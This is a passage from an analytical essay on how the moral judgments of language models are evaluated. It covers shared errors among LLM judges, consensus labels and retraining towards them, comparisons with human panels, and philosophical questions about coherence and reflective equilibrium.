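Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

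Weighting the raters doesn't reliably fix this either. In Kohli's study, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, while a simple majority vote scored 72.0%. The method did slightly better than the vote on another dataset. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

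A consensus label penalises a model that is right when most of the others are wrong. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they graded models against one model's answers. Models less accurate than the reference model scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models a pair of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same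 as a shared correct answer.

All these studies had answer keys. Measuring shared error on moral questions requires first choosing a reference, so the rates of shared error in these studies may not apply to moral questions. But the models learn from overlapping texts, and their developers train them to similar standards of acceptable conduct, so there is little reason to expect their moral errors to be more independent than the errors measured here.

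### Retraining a model towards the consensus

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a consensus label for moral judgments and then trained a dissenting model to match it. They started with 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, and GPT-4o-mini condensed each post to about 100 words. In the main experiment, four models that are now outdated (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 13B) scored the narrator's behaviour. Each gave separate scores between 0 and 1 for justice, virtue, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and common sense.

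To combine the scores, Yuan and colleagues adapted Dawid and Skene's idea to continuous numbers. They suppose that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model's scores form one bell curve for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones, both cut off at 0 and 1. If *a*ₘ is the score from model *m*, and *f*₁ₘ and *f*₀ₘ are its two curves, the consensus probability that the act is acceptable is:

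*γ* = ∏ *f*₁ₘ(*a*ₘ) / [∏ *f*₁ₘ(*a*ₘ) + ∏ *f*₀ₘ(*a*ₘ)]

The program alternates between estimating *γ* and re-estimating the curves. A model whose curves are narrow and far apart has more influence. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.66 for acts that the consensus counted as acceptable and 0.42 for the others, while Llama's averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Multiplying the curves assumes, again, that the models err independently.

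Yuan and colleagues then used the F1 score to measure how well each model's verdicts matched the consensus. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model accepts most of the acts that the consensus accepts and few others. Llama scored only 38 for deontology and 42 for utilitarianism, so they retrained it on those two theories. They changed only the numbers that represent the pieces of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" and a small added output layer, and they penalised large changes to the words' original meaning. Llama's scores rose to 59 for deontology and 50 for utilitarianism.

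With a fifth model in the group, the gains shrank to about six points each. In a group of four Llama models, retraining the weakest one lowered its scores. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to low agreement among these models, and argue that their method does not create consensus where none exists.

To check robustness, they added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. On all five theories, the fake model matched the consensus better than any real model under simple averaging. Under their own method, it scored between 42 and 56 and barely affected the others. The method therefore handles random noise well, but the test doesn't show how it handles an error that several models share.

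### "Coherence over correctness"

Yuan and colleagues write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that their framework "emphasizes coherence over correctness". They describe their evaluation as measuring alignment with a consensus that emerges from the models, and state that the method sets no definitive standard of moral correctness.

Other passages are harder to reconcile with this. They define the hidden variable behind the scores as the "true" moral acceptability of a scenario. That phrase alone proves little, because "true" is in quotation marks and "true label" is a standard term for this family of methods. But they also call models that depart from the consensus "misaligned" and "underperforming", and say that a systematic departure is probably due to conceptual misunderstanding. They treat successful retraining as a sign that the consensus contains coherent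 moral knowledge and that the model's misunderstanding has been remedied.

Llama 2 13B was a weak model and may well have misunderstood deontology. Its low score doesn't show this, because a model that understood deontology better than the others would also have scored low. The successful retraining shows that the consensus labels have a pattern, but not that Llama 2 13B had misunderstood deontology, since a model can learn any sufficiently regular set of labels, including the reversed judge's verdicts.

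The only outside comparison is a study with human annotators, which Yuan and colleagues call preliminary. People recruited online rated 400 of the scenarios on a six-point scale, for deontology and for utilitarianism. The consensus fell on the same side of the scale as the human ratings in 56% of cases for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. Where the ratings were extreme ("totally moral" or "totally immoral"), agreement rose to 68% and 78%.

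This is some evidence that the consensus is related to human judgment, especially in clear cases. On the full set the relation is weak. Tossing a coin would match about half the time, and if 60% of the human ratings fell on one side, always giving that answer would match 60% of the time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were not experts in either theory. They also compared the annotators only with the consensus. It would have been most useful to compare them with Llama before and after retraining, to see whether moving it towards the other models also moved it towards people.

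The prompt told each model that it represented a wide range of people's thoughts, and asked how likely the public was to perceive the behaviour as moral. The models' consensus is therefore partly a prediction of what people think, and comparing it with people's answers can test its accuracy.

In a smaller study, two groups of ten annotators, one Asian and one European, judged ten scenarios under both theories. The two groups gave the same verdict in 14 of the 20 cases, and the models' consensus matched that verdict in nine of the 14. In one scenario, an uncle who had bought his nephews an Xbox traded it for furniture after they neglected school and ignored repeated warnings. Both groups approved under both theories, but the consensus disapproved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such verdicts can offer "valuable alternative perspectives". That may be true, but they did not interpret Llama's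 departures from the consensus as favorably.

### Uses for a consensus label

A consensus label can help researchers find contested items. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve models' responses to over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. When the models disagreed strongly, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate their developer's specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. So disagreement is a good sign that the rules conflict or are unclear.

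Agreement among models is a worse guide to which questions are uncontested. Kim and Flanigan set aside ambiguous moral items by keeping only those on which most models agreed. This filter can keep questions that people disagree about, because it removes only those that the models disagree about.

Researchers can also use the label most models agree on to flag models that disagree with it. A model may disagree because it answers at random, misunderstands the task or holds a different view. Asking the same questions again would expose random answers, and reading the model's reasons may reveal a misunderstanding. Until someone has checked the model's answers, perhaps against a sample of human answers, the disagreement justifies examining the model but not retraining it.

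Finally, agreement can be worth measuring simply to find out how far models have converged, which requires no outside reference because the claim is only about the models. Kim and colleagues show why convergence matters by simulating 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Unsuitable applicants should do badly at every firm, but applicants whom the models undervalue for a shared bad reason can also be rejected everywhere. Similarly, someone who asks three chatbots about a moral dilemma may want to know whether they are getting more than one opinion.

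## What a claim of human-likeness requires

Human-likeness is the degree to which a model's answers, or its reasons, resemble those of a specified group of people. The claim that a model "judges as people do" is too vague to test until someone specifies the group, the kind of question, and the respect in which the model and the group are alike. Researchers then have to ask people in that group, because getting the same answer to a moral dilemma from three chatbots doesn't show that most people would give it too.

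Whether a model seems human-like can depend on which group of people it is compared with. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western cultures. The choice of questions also matters. Nearly everyone condemns shaking a baby, and a model that also condemns it may still have unusual views about assisted dying.

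Likeness can mean at least four things:

- **Majority verdict:** the model gives the answer that most of the group gives.
- **Spread of verdicts:** when researchers ask the model many times, its answers divide in the same proportions as the group's.
- **Reasons:** the model appeals to the considerations that the group appeals to.
- **Response to changes:** when a fact in the story changes, the model's verdict moves in the same direction as the group's, and about as far.

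A model can have one of these without the others. If 60% of a group thinks an act is permissible, a model that always answers "permissible" matches the majority but not the spread of opinion. In the invented evaluation, Model A matched the panel's majority on 78% of dilemmas. That result supports a claim about the majority verdicts of adults in one country on dilemmas of that kind, but not about their reasons or how divided they were.

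### Why comparing models is not enough

Suppose a dozen models answer the same 200 dilemmas and agree on nearly all of them. Most people in one country would side with the models on 190 dilemmas, and most people in another would do so on only 90. Comparing the models only with one another gives the same figures whichever country the claim is about, so those figures can't show whether the models resemble the people of either country.

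Models learn from text written by people, so their agreement probably carries some information about what people think, but only human data can show how much. In Yuan and colleagues' preliminary check, the consensus of several models matched human ratings only slightly more often than a coin toss would. If a check of this kind had found a close match, it would be reasonable to trust the models' agreement on similar questions about similar people, but the evidence that the models are human-like would still come from the human ratings in the check.

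### How consistent people are

People contradict themselves, so a high self-agreement score does not show that a model is human-like. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

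By then, 49% of the ratings had changed, by about two points on average, and 14% had crossed the midpoint of the scale, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. When 241 participants returned for a third round, only 16% said thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. People who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again, which would be surprising if they had found a good reason for the first change. Some of the instability may be measurement error, for instance because people don't take dilemmas in an online survey seriously.

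A model that always gave the same rating would therefore be less like one of these participants than a model whose ratings sometimes changed. It could still resemble the group's average, which is much steadier than individual ratings. If the individual changes were random, they would mostly cancel out, and the average of 288 people would typically move by only about a tenth of a point. How consistent a human-like model should be depends on whether it represents one person or the average of many. In either case, only repeated human answers show how much inconsistency is typical.

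Too little variation can make a model useless as a substitute for a group of people. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers tried to repeat 14 social-science studies with GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, in place of the participants. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave almost the same answers in every run, even to nuanced questions on politics, economics and moral philosophy. Those answers would have scored extremely well on a test of self-agreement.

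### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and Centa Strahovnik checked verdicts and reasons separately. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and had three people judge every item. Three of the leading models at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the items. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.1% of items on average, and pairs of these models on 91.2%.

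The first two figures are not directly comparable, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other measures agreement between two individuals. They therefore don't show that the models were as close to the annotators as the annotators were to one another. If pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of items, all three must have agreed on about 82%, and an average annotator must have sided with the majority about 94% of the time. That 94% is partly due to annotators' own votes counting towards the majority, but the models were probably still a little further from the majority than a typical annotator was.

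The annotators and models gave their reasons by marking which of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises, made an act wrong. The overlap between two answers is the number of principles in both divided by the number in at least one. If a person marks harm and truthfulness while a model marks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For the everyday moral items, the overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model.

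That gap is modest, since the annotators seldom chose the same principles as one another. The overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.69. A researcher who looked only at the models would have found broad agreement about why the acts were wrong, but people agreed far less, both with the models and with one another.

Items about excuses give stronger evidence that the models' reasons differ from the annotators'. In one, a driver is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and says no, because they stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The models seem to have responded more to the theft than to the question about the toll. Across all the items about excuses, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant",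 at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

The human judgments in this comparison came from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so the figures can't support a claim about people in general. Also, the reason a person or model chooses from a list doesn't show what produced the verdict.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a similar split in judgments of character. The study used an earlier experiment in which people read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague has been billing for treatment that never took place. Depending on the version, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave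 the same task to five models, telling each to answer as a German of a certain age and gender.

The average character ratings for the four versions correlated strongly with people's, at 0.90 to 0.95 in the comparison with the first of two human samples. A correlation over four averages is weak evidence, though. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 while rating the doctor who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who kept quiet. The changes in the ratings are more informative:

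| Rating of the doctor | Change among people when the doctor reports the fraud | Change among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acts from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wants to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acts from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wants to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor for reporting the fraud and saw it as an act of duty. They did not think the doctor any keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility. The models also rated the doctor more favorably, but all five gave higher ratings for the wish to help, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did. People who suspected hostility tended to rate the doctor's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

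Wu and Dreher used one story and did not register their analysis in advance. Many of the models' ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which can distort the apparent relationship between two ratings. That problem can't easily explain why people's ratings of helpfulness stayed flat while every model's rose.

### The correlation of 0.95

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported the best-known figure for the human-likeness of a model's moral judgments in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). They found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. The acts ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The researchers had first given the model 16 other scenarios, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023).

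A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on their level or scale, so a model whose ratings were all exactly double people's would have a perfect correlation of 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by Matthew Grizzard, that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The human averages took 57 different values, whereas one model's ratings took just nine and the other's took 16.

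Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether the 0.95 would hold if the scenarios' meaning changed. They took 30 of the scenarios and altered a few words, or even a single letter, so that each new sentence looked much like the old one but described a different act. Someone who cut off an old man's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". A campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

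| Judge | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, altered items | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. For the prisoners, people's rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35 and the model's from 3.86 to 3.81. Some changes did affect the models' ratings. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by more than two points, although it stayed negative and people's did not.

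The near-perfect correlations on the original items show little beyond an ability to tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones. People's average scores for these 30 items were all below −1.9 or above 2.3. A judge who gave one score to every good act and another to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages.

The drop on the altered items also has more than one cause. Many of the new sentences are bizarre, such as an offer to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog, and people's average ratings of them are closer together, which tends to lower any correlation. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed less than a fifth as much as people's. Its ratings of the altered items predicted people's ratings of them no better than people's ratings of the *original* items did (0.53 against 0.54), so using the model was about as accurate as ignoring the new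 wording. The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker, because although their ratings of the two versions were more alike than people's, the difference was not significant once Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

This experiment is a directional test in which people's answers determine how far a verdict should move. Without those answers, the result could easily have looked like a success, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99. A researcher who mistook the altered items for paraphrases would have reported this as excellent consistency.

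All four models are old, and newer ones may respond to a changed word more reliably. Results from other kinds of question are also mixed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) mainly shows how researchers' analytic choices change the match between simulated and human data, but it also cites this experiment alongside a more favourable one. In the second experiment, some models approximated the distribution of people's answers when the researchers designed the prompts carefully, but minor changes to a prompt's format could still alter the results dramatically.

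### When people disagree

A model can match the majority on every question and still give a false picture of a group that is divided. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, avoided majority labels by keeping every verdict. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, with 51,776 individual judgments of whether the narrator's behaviour was acceptable, or about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. The gap between the model and the people was then:

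Δ = | share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

If 95% of people find an act acceptable and a model rates it acceptable every time, Δ is 0.05. If only 55% of people do, the same model has a Δ of 0.45, although its answer matches the majority view in both cases.

Across all the dilemmas, the gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models, which were from OpenAI, and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models where people were almost evenly split. Some of that larger gap is chance, because a second group of 32 people from the same evenly split population would differ from the first by about 0.10 on average. The rest seems to arise because the models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable", on questions that divided people.

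Mixing several models' answers reduced the average gap only to 0.22, so the variety among models did not reproduce the variety among people. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender did not help either. Russo and colleagues came closer by giving models sets of values drawn from people's own explanations, which must be collected first.

The models' range of reasons was also narrower than people's. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The two lists shared nine values, so the models mostly appealed to values that people also mention often, but they relied much more heavily on a few of them.

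These figures depend partly on language models. One program extracted the values from the explanations, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. The commenters had judged the original posts, so some of the gap may come from the rewriting. But rewriting seems unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for contested dilemmas than for clear ones, unless close cases are more sensitive to small changes, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

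### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that studies of moral psychology need human subjects. One of their arguments, as Schröder and colleagues summarise it, is that a simulation of people needs checking against human data anyway, so researchers might as well use the human data. This argument goes too far when the aim is to estimate an overall rate, because a small human sample can correct a large number of model labels.

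Suppose a model calls 80% of the acts in 10,000 dilemmas acceptable, and researchers want to know what share a human panel would accept. They draw 200 of the dilemmas at random and have the panel vote on them. The model accepts 14 acts that the panel rejects, and rejects two that the panel accepts. The panel's acceptance rate on the sample is six percentage points (12/200) lower than the model's, and subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate of 74% for all 10,000. The 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points, so the true figure probably lies between 70% and 78%. The panel's 200 votes alone would have given a margin of about 6.1 points, and reducing it to 3.8 would have taken votes on about 500 dilemmas.

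Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) explains that it is valid because of how researchers draw the sample, and requires no assumption about how the model errs. A worse model only makes the estimate less precise. If the model and the panel had disagreed on 32 of the 200 dilemmas, 22 one way and 10 the other, the estimate would still be 74%, but its margin of error would be 5.5 points, only slightly smaller than with the panel alone. The method fails if the researchers pick easy dilemmas for the panel, or recruit the panel from a population other than the one their claim is about.

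The correction applies only to the total, so the researchers learn that the model accepts too many acts, but not which ones among the 9,800 that the panel never saw. They would need to collect the panel's reasons separately.

Asking the model more often can't replace the panel. Zhang and Martinez had seven models each judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one. On a balanced set of items, the ten ratings were so similar that they carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

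### Questions without a single answer

The correction assumes that the panel has one answer to each question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this assumption fails. Its final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. This differs from disagreement between people. A panel could split evenly on assisted dying because half its members firmly support it and half firmly oppose it, or because every member finds both answers defensible and picks one when forced to.

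A forced choice can make a model and a group of people look different even when their views are the same. Suppose 40% of people think that only "permissible" is a reasonable answer, 20% think that only "impermissible" is, and 40% think that both are. If three-quarters of the last group choose "permissible" when they have to pick, 70% of all responses will be "permissible". Now suppose a model's answers reflect the same mixture of views, but it picks "impermissible" three-quarters of the time when both answers are reasonable. Only 50% of its responses will be "permissible". The 20-point gap comes entirely from how people and the model choose between two answers that both count as reasonable.

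People with different views can also make the same forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes a careless mistake, forced choices can't reveal which answers people consider reasonable unless there is an option for every combination of reasonable answers. They suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable.

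The difference can affect which model researchers trust. In a case study on toxic online comments, Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as substitutes for human raters. The model chosen by the usual agreement measures performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who had not called a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. The result varied with this assumption. The study also concerned toxicity rather than moral permissibility, though people seem at least as likely to find two answers reasonable in a moral dilemma.

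Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference inherits the problem from the human labels it relies on. If the panel could choose only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the 74% in the example estimates how often its members would choose "acceptable" when limited to those two options. The margin of error does not cover the difference between those forced choices and what the members think. With a third option for "either answer is reasonable", the same 200 dilemmas would also show whether the model and people treat the same questions as open.

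## What a claim of moral correctness requires

A model can agree with most people and still be wrong, so a claim that its moral judgments are correct needs a normative reference, a standard of what the right answer is. Suppose a patient has an inherited disease that her sister may have too. The sister could start treatment early if she knew, but the patient forbids her doctor to tell the sister. Whether a model is correct to answer "keep the secret" depends on which standard researchers choose.

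### Kinds of normative reference

If the standard is a moral theory, a verdict is correct when it follows from the theory and the facts of the case. A utilitarian would want the doctor to tell the sister if that would produce more well-being than keeping quiet. The score leaves open whether the theory is true, and it also depends on estimates made by whoever applies the theory, such as how many patients would hide their symptoms if doctors broke confidences. Two utilitarians who estimate this differently may write different answer keys.

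A professional code is usually easier to apply, because people with experience of such cases wrote it to address them. If the doctor's code forbids disclosure without consent, "keep the secret" is correct in the sense that it complies with the code, but the code may not be a good one. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and a model that recommended this would have been correct by the professional norms of the time. A code also doesn't cover most dilemmas outside the profession.

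Experts can instead write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, describes MoReBench, a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, about 23 per scenario. A rubric for the doctor's case might give credit for considering the sister's health, the patient's trust, and the chance of persuading the patient to tell her sister herself. Two answers with opposite verdicts could both score highly, because "correct" here means that the reasoning meets the experts' criteria. Models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% on logical reasoning. These scores don't show whether the experts chose the right criteria, or whether a model that mentioned every consideration gave each one the right weight.

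People of almost every moral outlook agree on some easy cases, such as that it is wrong to run over a pedestrian to save a few seconds. MoralChoice, a dataset of 1,367 scenarios, includes both unambiguous and ambiguous cases. MINT Lab reports that most models chose the common-sense action in the unambiguous cases and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. On easy cases, "correct" means the verdict hardly anyone disputes. A model that fails them is alarming, but one that passes may still give poor advice to the doctor, whose case has no such agreement. Wide agreement can also be mistaken, as it was in the many past societies that accepted slavery.

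A text with a stated moral, such as a fable, also provides an answer key, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* uses this kind of key. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant refuses food to a starving grasshopper who sang all summer, and the usual moral is to prepare for hard times. A reader can identify that moral and still think the ant was cruel. A correct answer therefore shows that the model recognised the story's conventional moral, but not whether the moral is a good one or whether the model would apply it to anything else.

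### Majority opinion and correctness

In the invented evaluation, Model A matched the panel's majority on 78% of the dilemmas, which is a measure of human-likeness. Researchers can turn it into a measure of correctness by adding a premise. They might assume that the majority is usually right about such dilemmas, but checking that would require another standard of what is right. Or they might hold that an act is right for a society simply because most of its members accept it. This is a form of moral relativism, and it implies that the first people to object to an accepted practice are wrong by definition.

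*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) uses an analogy with arithmetic to distinguish predicting moral judgments from reasoning morally. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A system trained to predict their answers would learn to reproduce this error. Asked for 8 ÷ ½, it might answer 4 because most people do, and it would score better against their answers than a system that gave the right answer, 16. It could predict people's answers perfectly without any mathematical ability.

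The analogy is weak in one respect, because anyone can prove that 8 ÷ ½ is 16, but nobody has a comparable proof about the doctor and the two sisters. Even if there are no moral truths, though, a model could do more than predict people's judgments, because people make moral errors by their own standards, as the frequent reversals among Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A model that predicted all these people perfectly would reproduce shifts that they would regard as mistakes.

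A majority can even contradict itself when none of its members does. This problem is one reason why Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reject the idea of turning a group's judgments into ground truth. Suppose three people agree that breaking a certain promise was wrong if the promise was binding and breaking it did harm, and not otherwise. They answer three questions:

| Panel member | Was the promise binding? | Did breaking it do harm? | Was breaking it wrong? |
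|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the promise was binding, that breaking it did harm and that breaking it was not wrong. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would contradict the principle that all three people accept. Other ways of combining the answers avoid the contradiction. One is to vote only on the first two questions and deduce the third, but the verdict is then "wrong", which two of the three people reject. Snoswell and his co-authors see no way to choose among such methods.

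### The argument from coherence

If every normative reference is open to dispute, it is tempting to do without one. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No agreed moral truth is available to compare judgments with.
2. Without one, coherent judgments are the best that anyone can have.
3. So a model whose judgments are coherent judges as well as anyone can ask.

It is hard to deny that people disagree on hard cases. Facts alone won't produce agreement because, as Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, no one can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Knight writes that the only option left is to justify principles by appealing in some way to human judgment. This supports the search for coherence among human judgments, whereas the argument about models doesn't require the judgments to be human.

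The claim that coherent judgments are the best anyone can have could mean that the best judgments are always coherent, or that any coherent set of judgments is as good as the best. Only the second reading leads to the conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the first. Similarly, someone can follow the rules of chess, as every great player does, and still lose every game.

Anyone who relies on the argument also has to explain why coherence matters if there is no moral truth for it to help find. The essay *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* considers two common answers and finds neither satisfying. One is that some people just prefer their values to be consistent. The other is that inconsistency exposes a person to "money-pumps", sequences of choices that leave them where they started but poorer. Even if one of these answers worked, it would give a person a reason to make their own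 values consistent, but it wouldn't give other people a reason to adopt those values.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best support for the argument comes from reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of revising principles and judgments until they no longer conflict. Norman Daniels later elaborated the method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from considered judgments, meaning those made calmly, with adequate information and with nothing to gain from the answer.

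Suppose a woman believes that people should always keep their promises. She also believes that it would be right to miss a lunch appointment to rescue a drowning child. She can weaken the principle to allow for emergencies, or she can keep it and change her mind about the child. She does the same with other cases and principles until nothing conflicts.

If she only smooths out a few irregularities in her original views, she reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels wanted a wide one, for which she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about subjects like psychology and personal identity. Daniels adds that these background theories need some support of their own. If she accepted a theory of free will only because it justified her existing view of poverty, the theory would add nothing to the case for that view.

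A test of self-agreement covers very little of what reflective equilibrium requires. A model that gives the same verdict on a reworded dilemma has avoided one kind of conflict, but it may never have compared that verdict with a principle, let alone with the best arguments against the principle. So even someone who accepts reflective equilibrium as a standard of good judgment can't infer from a high consistency score that a model meets it.

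In 1979, Richard Brandt objected to the method itself. Being confident of a moral judgment is no reason to think it credible, and Brandt argued that nobody had given any other reason. If the judgments a person starts with have no credibility, making them fit together won't give them any, and the result may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "coherent fiction".

How strongly a set of moral judgments supports a principle depends on how credible each judgment is to begin with. Suppose ten judgments are all true if the principle is true, and all false if it is false. Suppose also that someone is 1.5 times as likely to make each judgment if it is true as if it is false, and errs independently on each. The ten judgments together then multiply the odds in favour of the principle by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so slightly credible judgments can add up to a strong case. But if the person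 is equally likely to make each judgment whether it is true or false, the factor for each is 1, and all ten together leave the odds unchanged.

*Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy seminar, sets out Daniels's two replies to Brandt. Brandt's objection treats moral judgments like reports of observations, which need a reliable observer. Daniels thought they were more like theoretical statements in science, because people support them with reasons and don't just describe the conditions in which they made them. He also considered the objection premature, because people can assess whether their starting judgments were credible only when they are closer to a wide equilibrium and have a better idea of what moral facts might be. This may be a fair request for patience with human inquiry, but it doesn't help researchers who have to score a model now.

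Michael DePaul defended the method but conceded to its critics that it guarantees neither true beliefs nor justified ones. Someone with sufficiently strange initial beliefs, and strange ideas about how to resolve conflicts, could end up accepting almost anything. He still thought it the only rational way to proceed, because any alternative requires people to stop reflecting, to leave out some of their beliefs for no good reason, or to believe something other than what their reflection supports.

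DePaul addresses his defence to the person doing the reflecting. For a researcher evaluating a model, Thomas Scanlon's treatment of disagreement is more useful. When someone else reaches a different equilibrium, Scanlon asks where the two lines of thought diverged and which person made the better choice at that point. He can accept the method without regarding the other person's principles as justified, unless he judges that their starting points and all their later steps were sound. A researcher who took the same attitude to a coherent model would have to assess its starting points using moral judgments from outside the model.

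### The coherent Caligula

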